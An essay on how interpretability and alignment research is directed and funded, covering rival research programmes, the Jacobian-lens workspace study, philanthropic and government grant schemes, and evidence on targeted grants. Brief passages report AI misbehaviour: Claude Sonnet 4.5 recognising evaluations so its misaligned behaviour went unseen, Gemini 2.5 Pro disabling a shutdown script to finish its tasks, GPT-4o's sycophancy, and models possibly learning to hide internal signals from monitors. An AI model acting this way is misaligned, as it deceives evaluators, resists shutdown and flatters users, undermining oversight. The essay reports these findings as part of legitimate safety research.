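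Sparse autoencoders still have supporters. When one paper reported that simple methods beat them at steering, which means pushing a model's behaviour by changing its activations, another replied that sparse autoencoders could outperform the simple methods. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* says that they did not help its author's own research, but calls them the best attempt so far to separate the concepts a language model uses. It also says that finding those concepts is the only way to understand such models fully.

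Someone who holds that view can accept every number in the DeepMind experiment. Losing to a linear probe on one task is at most a setback if the aim is to find a model's concepts, but it is a serious failure if the aim is a tool that does something new. So interpretability has no agreed standard for when work like this has succeeded. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving and propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, which suggests the field lacks one. The best evidence for shared standards is that the DeepMind team published results against a method it had spent much of the previous year developing, which suggests researchers can at least agree on which method did better in a particular comparison.

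### The ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Researchers agree more about the list of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind and MIT. But people can sign a long list without agreeing about what to do first, and by the end of 2025 researchers were arguing openly about priorities.

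In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the DeepMind team he leads had turned away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour it now cared about, that of large models working through long tasks. It would instead choose problems that mattered for the safety of very advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that should show whether the research is getting closer to its real goal. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that the most ambitious version of the field's goal was probably dead.

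The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

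Pragmatic researchers do not always look inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This was a sensible way to solve the problem, but an agency that had funded interpretability might question whether the work counted as interpretability. The team accepts that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and thinks the name unimportant.

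*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for still pursuing full understanding. It reasons that engineers who know why a safety method works can better judge when it will stop working, and that future systems will probably differ greatly from present ones. It also points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, and the explanation left out another large part of the network.

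The OpenAI team has since trained models in which most connections are zero. In these models, it can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages from general training text rather than only from the kind of sentence it was studying. But it built these small models to be readable, and the essay only guesses that the method can be extended to existing models. The essay also acknowledges that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest measures anyone has devised. It argues that a field with so much room for improvement can measure its progress, though a funder might reasonably be less encouraged by the score.

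One reply to the essay argued that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to be certain about a single question, the person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. When researchers disable a component, other parts of the network also partly compensate, so it is hard to tell what the component was doing. Another commenter defended the ambitious programme over the pragmatic one, arguing that developers who correct a model whenever an internal signal looks suspicious may teach it to hide whatever produces the signal, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay from 2026, adds that proxy tasks reward any method that beats a simple baseline, even if it produces no understanding.

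The two sides may agree on much of the practical work, but a factual question between them remains open. The critic who called full understanding unattainable thought it "quite plausible that we don't disagree much on what actions to take", and DeepMind's team also thinks that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven basic science. The open question is whether large networks contain an explanation that people could follow, because the ambitious programme can succeed completely only if they do. Smith and colleagues said it was unclear whether the "true concepts" that sparse autoencoders are supposed to find even exist. The ambitious essay concedes that full understanding might be impossible and treats the work as a bet that it is not. A funder cannot settle the question by asking each side to state its goals more clearly.

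Researchers in the two programmes would probably also list different results if asked separately for the five most valuable. The ambitious essay expresses hope for an interpretable GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. DeepMind's team might leave that off its list, since it wants stronger justification for work on tiny models than for work on current ones.

### Predicting what a model will do

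The strongest recent evidence that interpretability can make successful predictions came from Anthropic in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines whether language models have developed something that functions like the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in separate processes outside awareness, and a small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where a person can report it and reason with it. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

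It started by looking for representations that a model is disposed to put into words. For each layer ℓ it calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Here h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in a text. The derivative measures how a small change there would affect the final layer at t′, which is the same position or a later one. The team averaged the derivative over positions and a thousand prompts to capture a general tendency rather than a peculiarity of one text. Multiplying activations by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's last step, which converts activations into words, produces a ranked list of words. The team named this method the Jacobian lens.

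The lists often contained words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. For instance, "fake" and "injection" appeared when the team gave a model fabricated search results. The team could also swap one word's representation for another's. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it kept writing in Spanish when it only had to continue the text. The model seemed to use one representation of the language to answer questions and something else to write in it.

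The most impressive test started from the theory that a model reasons with the same representations it would use to speak. If so, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. The team trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations when no one interrupted it, although the team had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. Few people would have expected this result without the theory, and the prediction could easily have failed, so the result is stronger evidence than a list of features with plausible names.

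The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the neuroscientific theory, called the finding a landmark but thought some parallels with the brain remained unproven. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, but this had not been fully shown for the model. The model's workspace also seemed to hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although later analysis suggested only about six coherent ideas. The training experiment assumes only that some representations affect both what a model says and how it reasons, a more modest claim that doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

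Nanda's contribution to the commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. This is a good sign for the field, because he leads the team that had turned away from ambitious interpretability. Sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens also have much in common. Both treat a feature as a direction in activation space, though autoencoders are used to find directions that compress the activations well, and the lens to find directions that affect the model's output.

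But DeepMind's researchers also predicted that a few meaningful features would detect harmful requests more reliably than a linear probe, and they were wrong. Interpretability's theories therefore correctly predict some new cases, but nobody can yet say in advance which ones. An agency could learn more by letting sceptics choose the next cases.

### Claims that the field is more settled

A commenter on the pragmatic essay came close to saying that interpretability already has a paradigm. Citing Kuhn, the commenter argued that a field proves it has become paradigmatic by solving the sort of problems DeepMind's team had proposed. But the quoted line from Kuhn is about problems that a group of practitioners "has come to recognize as acute", and interpretability researchers still disagree about which problems those are. DeepMind's team also tells researchers to use whatever method works, starting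 with the simplest. This may be good advice, but it is nearly the opposite of a paradigm, which would determine the methods they use.

Shared practice is a better argument that the field has a working framework. Researchers in different camps use linear probes, disable components to see what changes and treat features as directions, so they can build on each other's experiments without agreeing on what an explanation is. But the framework is limited. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations within mechanistic interpretability, each with its own goals and assumptions, and they list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

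In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) answers critics who doubt that the field is worth pursuing. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect them completely, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also gives examples of interpretability leading to better models. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, influenced the design of new kinds of network.

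Potts conceded much more on safety. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to, and he advised the field to diversify away from AI safety. The later audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to the kind of success he wanted. His replies are a good defence of funding interpretability, but they don't suggest that the field is settled, and he wants it to continue in a "creative, chaotic way".

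The boldest claim of approaching maturity is about deep learning as a whole. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They cite five kinds of evidence, including simplified networks that can be solved exactly and simple empirical laws, such as those relating a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. They want the theory to make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and some parts already do.

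This is a reasonable forecast, and its authors acknowledge that no unified framework exists yet. They say the finished theory would be "paradigm-setting", which implies that there is no paradigm yet. The theory would also answer a different question from the one interpretability researchers study. Learning mechanics mainly describes overall statistics of training, and they compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. A doctor who knows how error falls as models grow still doesn't know why a particular model made a particular diagnosis. The theory could give interpretability better foundations, but progress on it would not show that interpretability had matured.

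An agency would do better to judge the parts of interpretability separately, as Hohlfeld did with cancer research. Detecting a property that people can already label, such as harmful intent, is close to ordinary engineering. Linear probes do this with little compute and, in the DeepMind experiment, worked on unfamiliar data. An agency could specify such a tool in some detail, provided it tested the tool on the cases it cared about. Discovering properties that nobody thought to look for is less settled. Researchers have found surprises with both sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, but they can't yet say how much these methods miss. A complete explanation of a large model is the least settled goal. Even the ambitious essay, by its own account, has no watertight definition of full understanding, so an agency that called for a complete explanation would have to define the term itself.

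### Alignment research

Alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. In the comments on the pragmatic essay, one critic complained that "whole swathes of the field" were not even trying to do the kind of work that could solve misalignment, and wanted more researchers to aim at a fundamental understanding of intelligence. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. One did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought that such steps could still greatly reduce the risk. If asked for the five results that would most advance the subject, some of these researchers would list discoveries about the nature of intelligence and others would list safeguards for the next generation of models.

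Agreement on a test doesn't give alignment researchers a standard of success either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour largely because it could tell that it was being tested. Liebig's critics didn't have this problem with field trials, because wheat doesn't grow differently when it is being tested. Researchers can agree about whether a particular change reduces a particular behaviour in a current model, as with the sycophancy of GPT-4o, but they find it much harder to agree that a model has the right aims.

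Prediction is harder still, because the most important cases involve systems that don't exist yet. DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's language models, while the ambitious essay predicts that very advanced AI will look very different. Experiments on current models are a fair test of an alignment theory if DeepMind's team is right, but if the essay is right, a theory could pass them all and still fail on the advanced systems. An agency can still pay for work on a specific problem, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But if it commissions a general theory of alignment, it also takes a side in the dispute about what alignment is.

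## Who directs interpretability and alignment research now

An agency that commissions interpretability or alignment research joins others that have steered both fields for years. AI companies decide what their own teams study, a few philanthropic funders pay for much of the work at non-profits, and governments have added smaller programmes since 2025. Nearly all of them choose topics, some also favour a method, and a few calls for proposals presuppose a theory.

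### Companies and training programmes

A company steers research by assigning its staff. DeepMind's interpretability team could change direction without publishing a call for proposals or persuading a review panel. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), set the company's researchers a target of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He also tried to influence competitors, writing that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain their decisions, and that rivals who disliked the prospect should invest more in it themselves.

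Anthropic also invests in interpretability start-ups, including Goodfire, which raised $50 million in April 2025. A start-up needs customers, so it has a reason to prefer methods that work on a customer's model now over methods that might explain all models later.

Training programmes influence research methods through their choice of mentors. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with established researchers, and a newcomer will probably learn the mentor's methods first. People from MATS, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped Sharkey and colleagues write the field's list of open problems. An agency that bases a call for proposals on that list is already taking advice from companies and training programmes.

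### Philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends far more on AI safety than the public grant programmes. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August.

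In 2025 Open Philanthropy held an open call offering $40 million for work in 21 research areas, including "finding feature representations", "activation monitoring" and "more transparent architectures". Both researchers who extract features and researchers who build readable models could apply. The call steered applicants' topics and, in several areas, their methods. Applicants who proposed to find features also had to assume that models have them, an assumption that researchers at DeepMind have questioned.

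The largest recent grants went to particular organisations. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, will get more than $70 million over two years. Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, received $160 million. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation about the grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving moves this fast because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years. The drawback is that a few grantmakers do the job Polanyi gave to scientific opinion, and when they back an organisation with a single approach, they also steer theory.

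Applicants who turn to a different organisation may still depend on the same funders. The non-profit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI also distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy to other researchers. In *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, it explained that it had too few staff to consider anyone who had not been nominated by experts with a strong record. This restriction is understandable, but it favours people whom the field's leaders already know.

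Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, ran two relevant calls in 2026. The interpretability call closed on 26 May. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists its terms as $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years. Applicants could work on detecting deception by language models, making the models more truthful, or applying such methods. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), the funder welcomed "any relevant technical methods or evaluation", so it chose a narrow topic but left the method open. Schmidt Sciences explained that nobody yet had a universal detector of deceptive behaviour or a reliable way to make models completely truthful.

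The call's example of deception was a model that "knowingly" gives misleading advice. To detect that, a researcher needs some account of what it means for a model to know something. Two applicants with different accounts could both satisfy the call, build detectors that measure different things, and report success.

The other call, for a "Science of Trustworthy AI", offered Schmidt Sciences grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million. The first question in its research agenda is why models still learn what Schmidt Sciences calls "effective goals" that fail in new conditions, despite today's safety training. This is mostly a choice of topic, but it also describes the failures in terms of goals, and some alignment researchers would describe them differently.

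### Government programmes

Britain has the most developed public programme. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, started the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and a Canadian research institute, so only part of the money is public.

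The February announcement also promised a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who began moving into alignment with plans to apply to the second round will need to find other funding for now.

In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI says it deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Polanyi, by contrast, advised following distinguished scientists when choosing topics. AISI's approach can counteract fashions in research, and it suits a field in which researchers may be eminent only because their school got there first. But some ideas are neglected for good reasons, so AISI's staff must be right about which ones deserve more attention.

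*Interpretability*, a list of research questions published by UK AISI, mixes topics, methods and theory. It begins with the practical problem of telling when a model is lying. One question, which researchers from any school could work on, is whether a detector that seems to track a model's beliefs might actually track what the model thinks the user believes. Another item is a request for a method, cheaper training of sparse autoencoders, though UK AISI also warns that they have known flaws. A more theoretical question is whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that a very capable model would have to use to deceive anyone. The agenda doesn't assume that there are. UK AISI says it also invited projects on problems outside its lists, so its steering is fairly gentle.

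Another of the institute's schemes, the Challenge Fund, gives it influence after the topic is settled. The fund awards £50,000 to £200,000 a project. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, shortlisted applicants revise their proposals with a sponsor on the institute's staff. The institute then pays grantees monthly in arrears when they report on milestones. This procedure makes official the bargaining over proposals that Knorr-Cetina observed.

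The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, openly steers researchers towards a particular method. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, focuses on formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a written specification. One current call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team working on cyber defence. ARIA says it is testing the hypothesis that AI can make such proofs practical on a large scale. Specifying a method is less risky here than in interpretability because people can check whether a proof is valid even if they disagree about almost everything else.

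In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with help from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's centre for AI standards. It also called for the next national strategy for AI research to prioritise these subjects. The plan did not specify research methods or a budget.

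### Public money beside company money

The Alignment Project's whole first round came to about $36 million, and Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone is more than four times as large. The $36 million figure assumes about $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which lists the company's £5.6 million gift to the project as $7.5 million.

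Nobody can make the same comparison with company spending on interpretability, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not publish the figure. Any rough estimate depends heavily on guesses. If each company employed 50 interpretability researchers, at $1 million a year each for pay and computing, the three would together spend $150 million a year. If a quarter of the Alignment Project's first round, or $9 million, went to interpretability, the companies would spend about seventeen times that amount in a single year. With 20 researchers per company at half a million dollars each, they would spend about three times as much.

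American public money could change this comparison, but the share that goes to interpretability is also unknown. NSF's *Super Intelligence* reports investments of over $700 million a year in AI research of all kinds. If 5% of that went to interpretability, it would be $35 million, more than the companies spend under the lower assumption. Companies probably spend more on interpretability than governments do, since they employ large teams and own the models, but the public figures aren't enough to establish this.

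Some larger sums in the news are easy to mistake for funding devoted to interpretability and alignment. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that AISI would get an extra £120 million, but much of the institute's work is testing models. Its annual budget was already about £66 million, against $10 million for its American counterpart, according to an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*. Washington pledged $5 billion in July, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), but the money is for using AI in science, and the pledge doesn't specify how much will go to understanding AI. Overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027.

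Adding up the announcements would also count some money twice. OpenAI's gift is part of the Alignment Project's total, and Open Philanthropy's $12 million appears again as FAR.AI's grants. Some commitments cover several years, and donations of computing time often have no published price. NSF has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, as an executive order of September 2026 requires, so anyone who tracks grants by searching for the old term may wrongly conclude that they have fallen.

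### The case for steering, and a sceptical reply

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI exist because people can't see inside the models. Developers can't rule out that a model is deceiving them, and they find jailbreaks only by chance. He thinks the science is finally on the right track. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, although he suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. They had also run a test in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with interpretability tools.

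Dario Amodei worries that AI may advance faster than interpretability. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wants more researchers in companies and universities to work on interpretability. He also wants the United States to restrict chip exports to China, hoping that a US lead of a year or two would give the research time to catch up.

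This argument assumes that researchers know roughly where the field is going and mainly need more people and time. If the field is going in the wrong direction, recruiting more people quickly would make the mistake harder to reverse. Amodei opposes requiring companies to carry out such scans, since it is "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He proposes only that they disclose how they test their models, which seems a sensible limit.

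The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, made a similar case to the US government in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It makes three recommendations, each requiring more of the field than the one before. First, the government should fund foundational research through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results. Second, agencies should sign research agreements with companies and interpretability groups, which would look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes use and try to repair them. Third, agencies should prefer systems that are easier to interpret when they buy AI for such uses.

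To fund foundational research, an agency need only assume that there is something worth finding out. Repairing a model requires a method that works on the particular fault, and according to the memo, existing ways of editing a model's knowledge often damage its performance elsewhere. Preferring interpretable systems requires officials to rank systems by interpretability, which FAS calls "currently challenging". FAS also says that standard measures of interpretability may be premature. If an agency adopted the preference now, it would still need a ranking, and companies would design their products to score well on it.

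Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reply that mechanistic work has had enough time to prove itself. They describe a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones in another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

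Like the critic who called full understanding unattainable, they blame these failures on the models' complexity. An explanation short enough to grasp must leave out the odd cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Explaining one decision at a time only partly meets this objection. The reason for one rejected loan might fit in a paragraph, but a regulator usually wants to know about the loans nobody has examined yet.

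Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders to scale down mechanistic work and judge it by its record rather than by the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. They recommend representation engineering, which involves finding patterns across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is competing for the same funding. Their claim that the returns from mechanistic work were "roughly nonexistent" looks too strong after the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 2026 experiments with the Jacobian lens. But both worked by finding and changing directions in a model's activations, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, so the results are better evidence for studying models' internals than for tracing them part by part.

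This dispute is largely about method, so an agency could fund interpretability research without settling it. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends public money for both approaches because each has a known weakness. Mechanistic tools can be precise in narrow cases but are often unreliable. One component researchers found seemed to detect words beginning with S but often missed "short". Representation methods are easier to use but imprecise, so suppressing "toxicity" in a model may also suppress justified confrontation.

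Amodei and FAS make the argument from urgency sound stronger than it is. If interpretability needs until 2030 or later and very powerful AI comes sooner, extra money helps only if it speeds up the research enough or if partial results are useful. Otherwise, the same deadline is a reason to fund safeguards that would be ready earlier. Amodei does believe every advance helps a little, and FAS says interpretability should be one part of a wider safety strategy.

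### When AI agents do some of the research

All these funders have mostly paid for people's time, but much of Resolution's grant may pay for the work of AI systems. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and another $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution will spend some of the money on running AI models that help with theoretical reasoning, and some on processors for small and medium-sized experiments. It believes that the best models can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check an answer than experimenters who are trying to raise a score.

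AI agents make research easier to redirect. A scientist who has spent five years on sparse autoencoders gives up skill and standing by switching to another topic, but an AI agent does not. A director with enough computing for a thousand agent runs a week might put 900 into sparse autoencoders and 100 into linear probes, then reverse the proportions the following week. Whoever allocates the computing therefore has some of the control over topic and method that used to belong to researchers, who could refuse to switch.

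Automation also favours questions whose answers are easy to check. If an agent produces 500 proofs, a computer can verify those written in a formal language, but no computer can tell whether 500 explanations of a model's behaviour are any good. A director who wants usable output will therefore be tempted to assign agents to the questions that are easy to check. In alignment, this could favour mathematical theories whatever their merits, because a valid proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and someone still has to find out whether those assumptions fit a real model.

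Running many copies of one system carries another risk. If a thousand agents built from the same model approach problems in the same way and miss the same possibilities, they could be little better than the single mind Polanyi warned of, even without a central director. An agency could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and by letting researchers from rival schools each set problems for a share of the runs.

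Researchers outside the big companies have to buy or borrow much of this computing from those companies. UK AISI offers Alignment Project researchers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, and Amazon's cloud business is one of the project's backers. This lets academics run experiments they could not otherwise afford. But a company can also affect their research by raising a price or by retiring or restricting a model, even if nobody there has an opinion about the research. A government that wants its researchers to be free to pursue a theory the companies dislike may have to pay for computing that the companies do not control.

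## Moving researchers with targeted grants

For now, most funders still have to persuade people to change subjects, though AI agents may eventually do much of the work. A researcher who moves to a new subject loses time, skill and standing, which economists call a switching cost. A funder can try to offset this loss with a targeted call, a grant competition in which the funder sets the topic and sometimes the method. In the usual alternative, an investigator-initiated grant, the researcher proposes both. Several studies since 2020 have tracked researchers' publications to see whether targeted calls change what they work on. Most found some movement, but it was often temporary, and much of it may have come from people already close to the topic or heading towards it.

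### Measuring a change of direction

These studies rely on topic similarity, a text-based score of how close a researcher's publications are to the subject of a call. The economist Kyle Myers, whose work on American medical research is the usual starting point, took his version from an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. As Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, applied it, the algorithm gives each topic j in a document a the weight

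w(j,a) = λ(j,a) × √(1/f(j)).

Here λ(j,a) rises with the number of times the topic appears in the document, and f(j) is how common the topic is across all documents. The similarity of two documents is then

Sim(a,b) = sum over all topics of w(j,a) × w(j,b).

Two papers get a high score if they both keep mentioning the Zika virus, but a shared mention of patients adds little to the score because most medical papers mention them.

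Suppose an agency runs an interpretability call and scores the winners' papers before and after. On a hundred-point scale, their average similarity to the call rises from 30 to 42. The agency might announce that its money moved them by 12 points, but interest in language models was growing everywhere in those years, and some of the winners would have drifted towards the topic without a grant. To allow for this, an evaluator finds matched controls, who are researchers in the same field with similar careers and publications but no grant. If the controls went from 30 to 38 over the same years, then

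effect = (42 − 30) − (38 − 30) = 4 points.

Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences. In this invented example, two-thirds of the apparent effect was general drift.

The difference-in-differences calculation assumes that, without the call for proposals, winners and controls would have shifted toward the field at the same rate. Evaluators can match researchers on their publications but not on their plans. A physicist who had already decided to take up interpretability is more likely to apply than an equally qualified colleague who hadn't, and she would probably have moved anyway. The calculation would still attribute her move to the grant.

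Rejected applicants make a better comparison in this respect, because they also wanted to do the work. But reviewers may have chosen the winners partly because they were already committed to the topic, and some of the losers will find money elsewhere. Gläser and Laudel, discussing studies of peer review, call unsuccessful applicants an inherently problematic control group. Writing the application may also change what researchers do next, whatever the reviewers decide. Comparing winners with losers therefore estimates what the money added once people had applied. Comparing all applicants with people who never applied also captures the influence of the call, but doesn't separate it from what the applicants already planned to do.

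### The cost of a new direction in medical research

Myers studied targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they used calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Congress also regularly asks for research on particular diseases. The calls were therefore often for work that scientists had not been proposing on their own. An agency that wants to bring people into a new field is in the same situation.

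He compared about 140,000 potential applicants with each call, which gave him some 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The scientist applied in only about one in 1,800 of these pairs. Scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money or was more similar to their earlier work, but similarity mattered much more. In the appendix models that put the two on a common scale, a typical difference in similarity had between three and nine times the effect of a typical difference in money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had an effect roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile.

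Myers used these two effects to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. If a scientist is as likely to apply to a distant call with a lot of money as to a nearby call with less, the extra money must be making up for the extra distance. Myers also allowed for the number of rivals each applicant could expect, since a generous call attracts more of them. According to Myers's summary of the results, a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million (more than any common NIH grant pays) to be willing to make a 30% change, measured by how much a new project differs from earlier ones.

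The projects can be similar enough that most outsiders would regard them as the same kind of work. In one of his examples, a researcher's latest project was a trial of a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and one at an average distance would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. His estimates imply that the researcher would want about four times as much expected funding to find the more distant project as attractive as the close one.

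The $4 million is an estimate of what it would take to move a typical scientist with money alone, not a minimum price. Myers notes that changes of about 30% are common in his data, although the calls offered only $2–3 million to be shared among the winners. Scientists who made such changes must have had other reasons to like the topic, and calls mostly attract scientists like these.

To find out what happened after the award, Myers compared equally good NIH proposals that had different chances of being funded. Panels organised by scientific field judge the quality of proposals, which then compete for money within institutes mostly organised by disease, and one institute may have more to spend that year than another. The difference in chances has nothing to do with the applicants' plans, so this is a much better comparison than one between all winners and all losers. Winners published more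 than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers thinks this suggests that a lasting change may need much larger sums. Scientists may instead have done the work while the money lasted and then gone back to what they knew best.

Targeted research also cost the NIH more per project, with awards made through calls about 8 to 22% larger than comparable open ones, depending on how Myers compared them. But he found that the extra cost "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants. Applicants to the calls went on to publish an average of 10.3 papers as first or last author, compared with 9.0 for applicants to open competitions. When he adjusted most fully for differences in applicants and their projects, however, winning either kind of grant raised the impact of the journals a scientist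 published in by about 7%. The advantage seems to come from the people a call attracts, so another funder can't assume its own calls will have the same advantage.

A later survey also found that grants matter more for whom they attract than for how they change people. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American professors a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would affect their research. Realistic changes in size or length, about 15 to 30%, altered the chance that they would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors were more inclined to expand their existing projects when offered larger grants, and to try something less related to their current work when offered smaller ones. They could spend the money on any project, so the survey doesn't test targeted calls directly, but it suggests that a funder who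 wants newcomers shouldn't simply offer more money.

Myers also proposes paying scientists just to change their laboratory's focus. He knows of no grant that does this, since funders nearly always expect research in return. A grant for a year of retraining would cover the switching cost directly. For instance, an agency could offer a neuroscientist a salary and a place in an interpretability group without requiring a paper by the end of the year.

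### Other fields and countries

Energy research offers a more encouraging result. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists funded by the US Department of Energy and the NSF with matched controls. After the award, the funded scientists' publications moved closer to the grant's topic than the controls' did. The effect was largest under ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists from outside the field, and smaller under general NSF calls.

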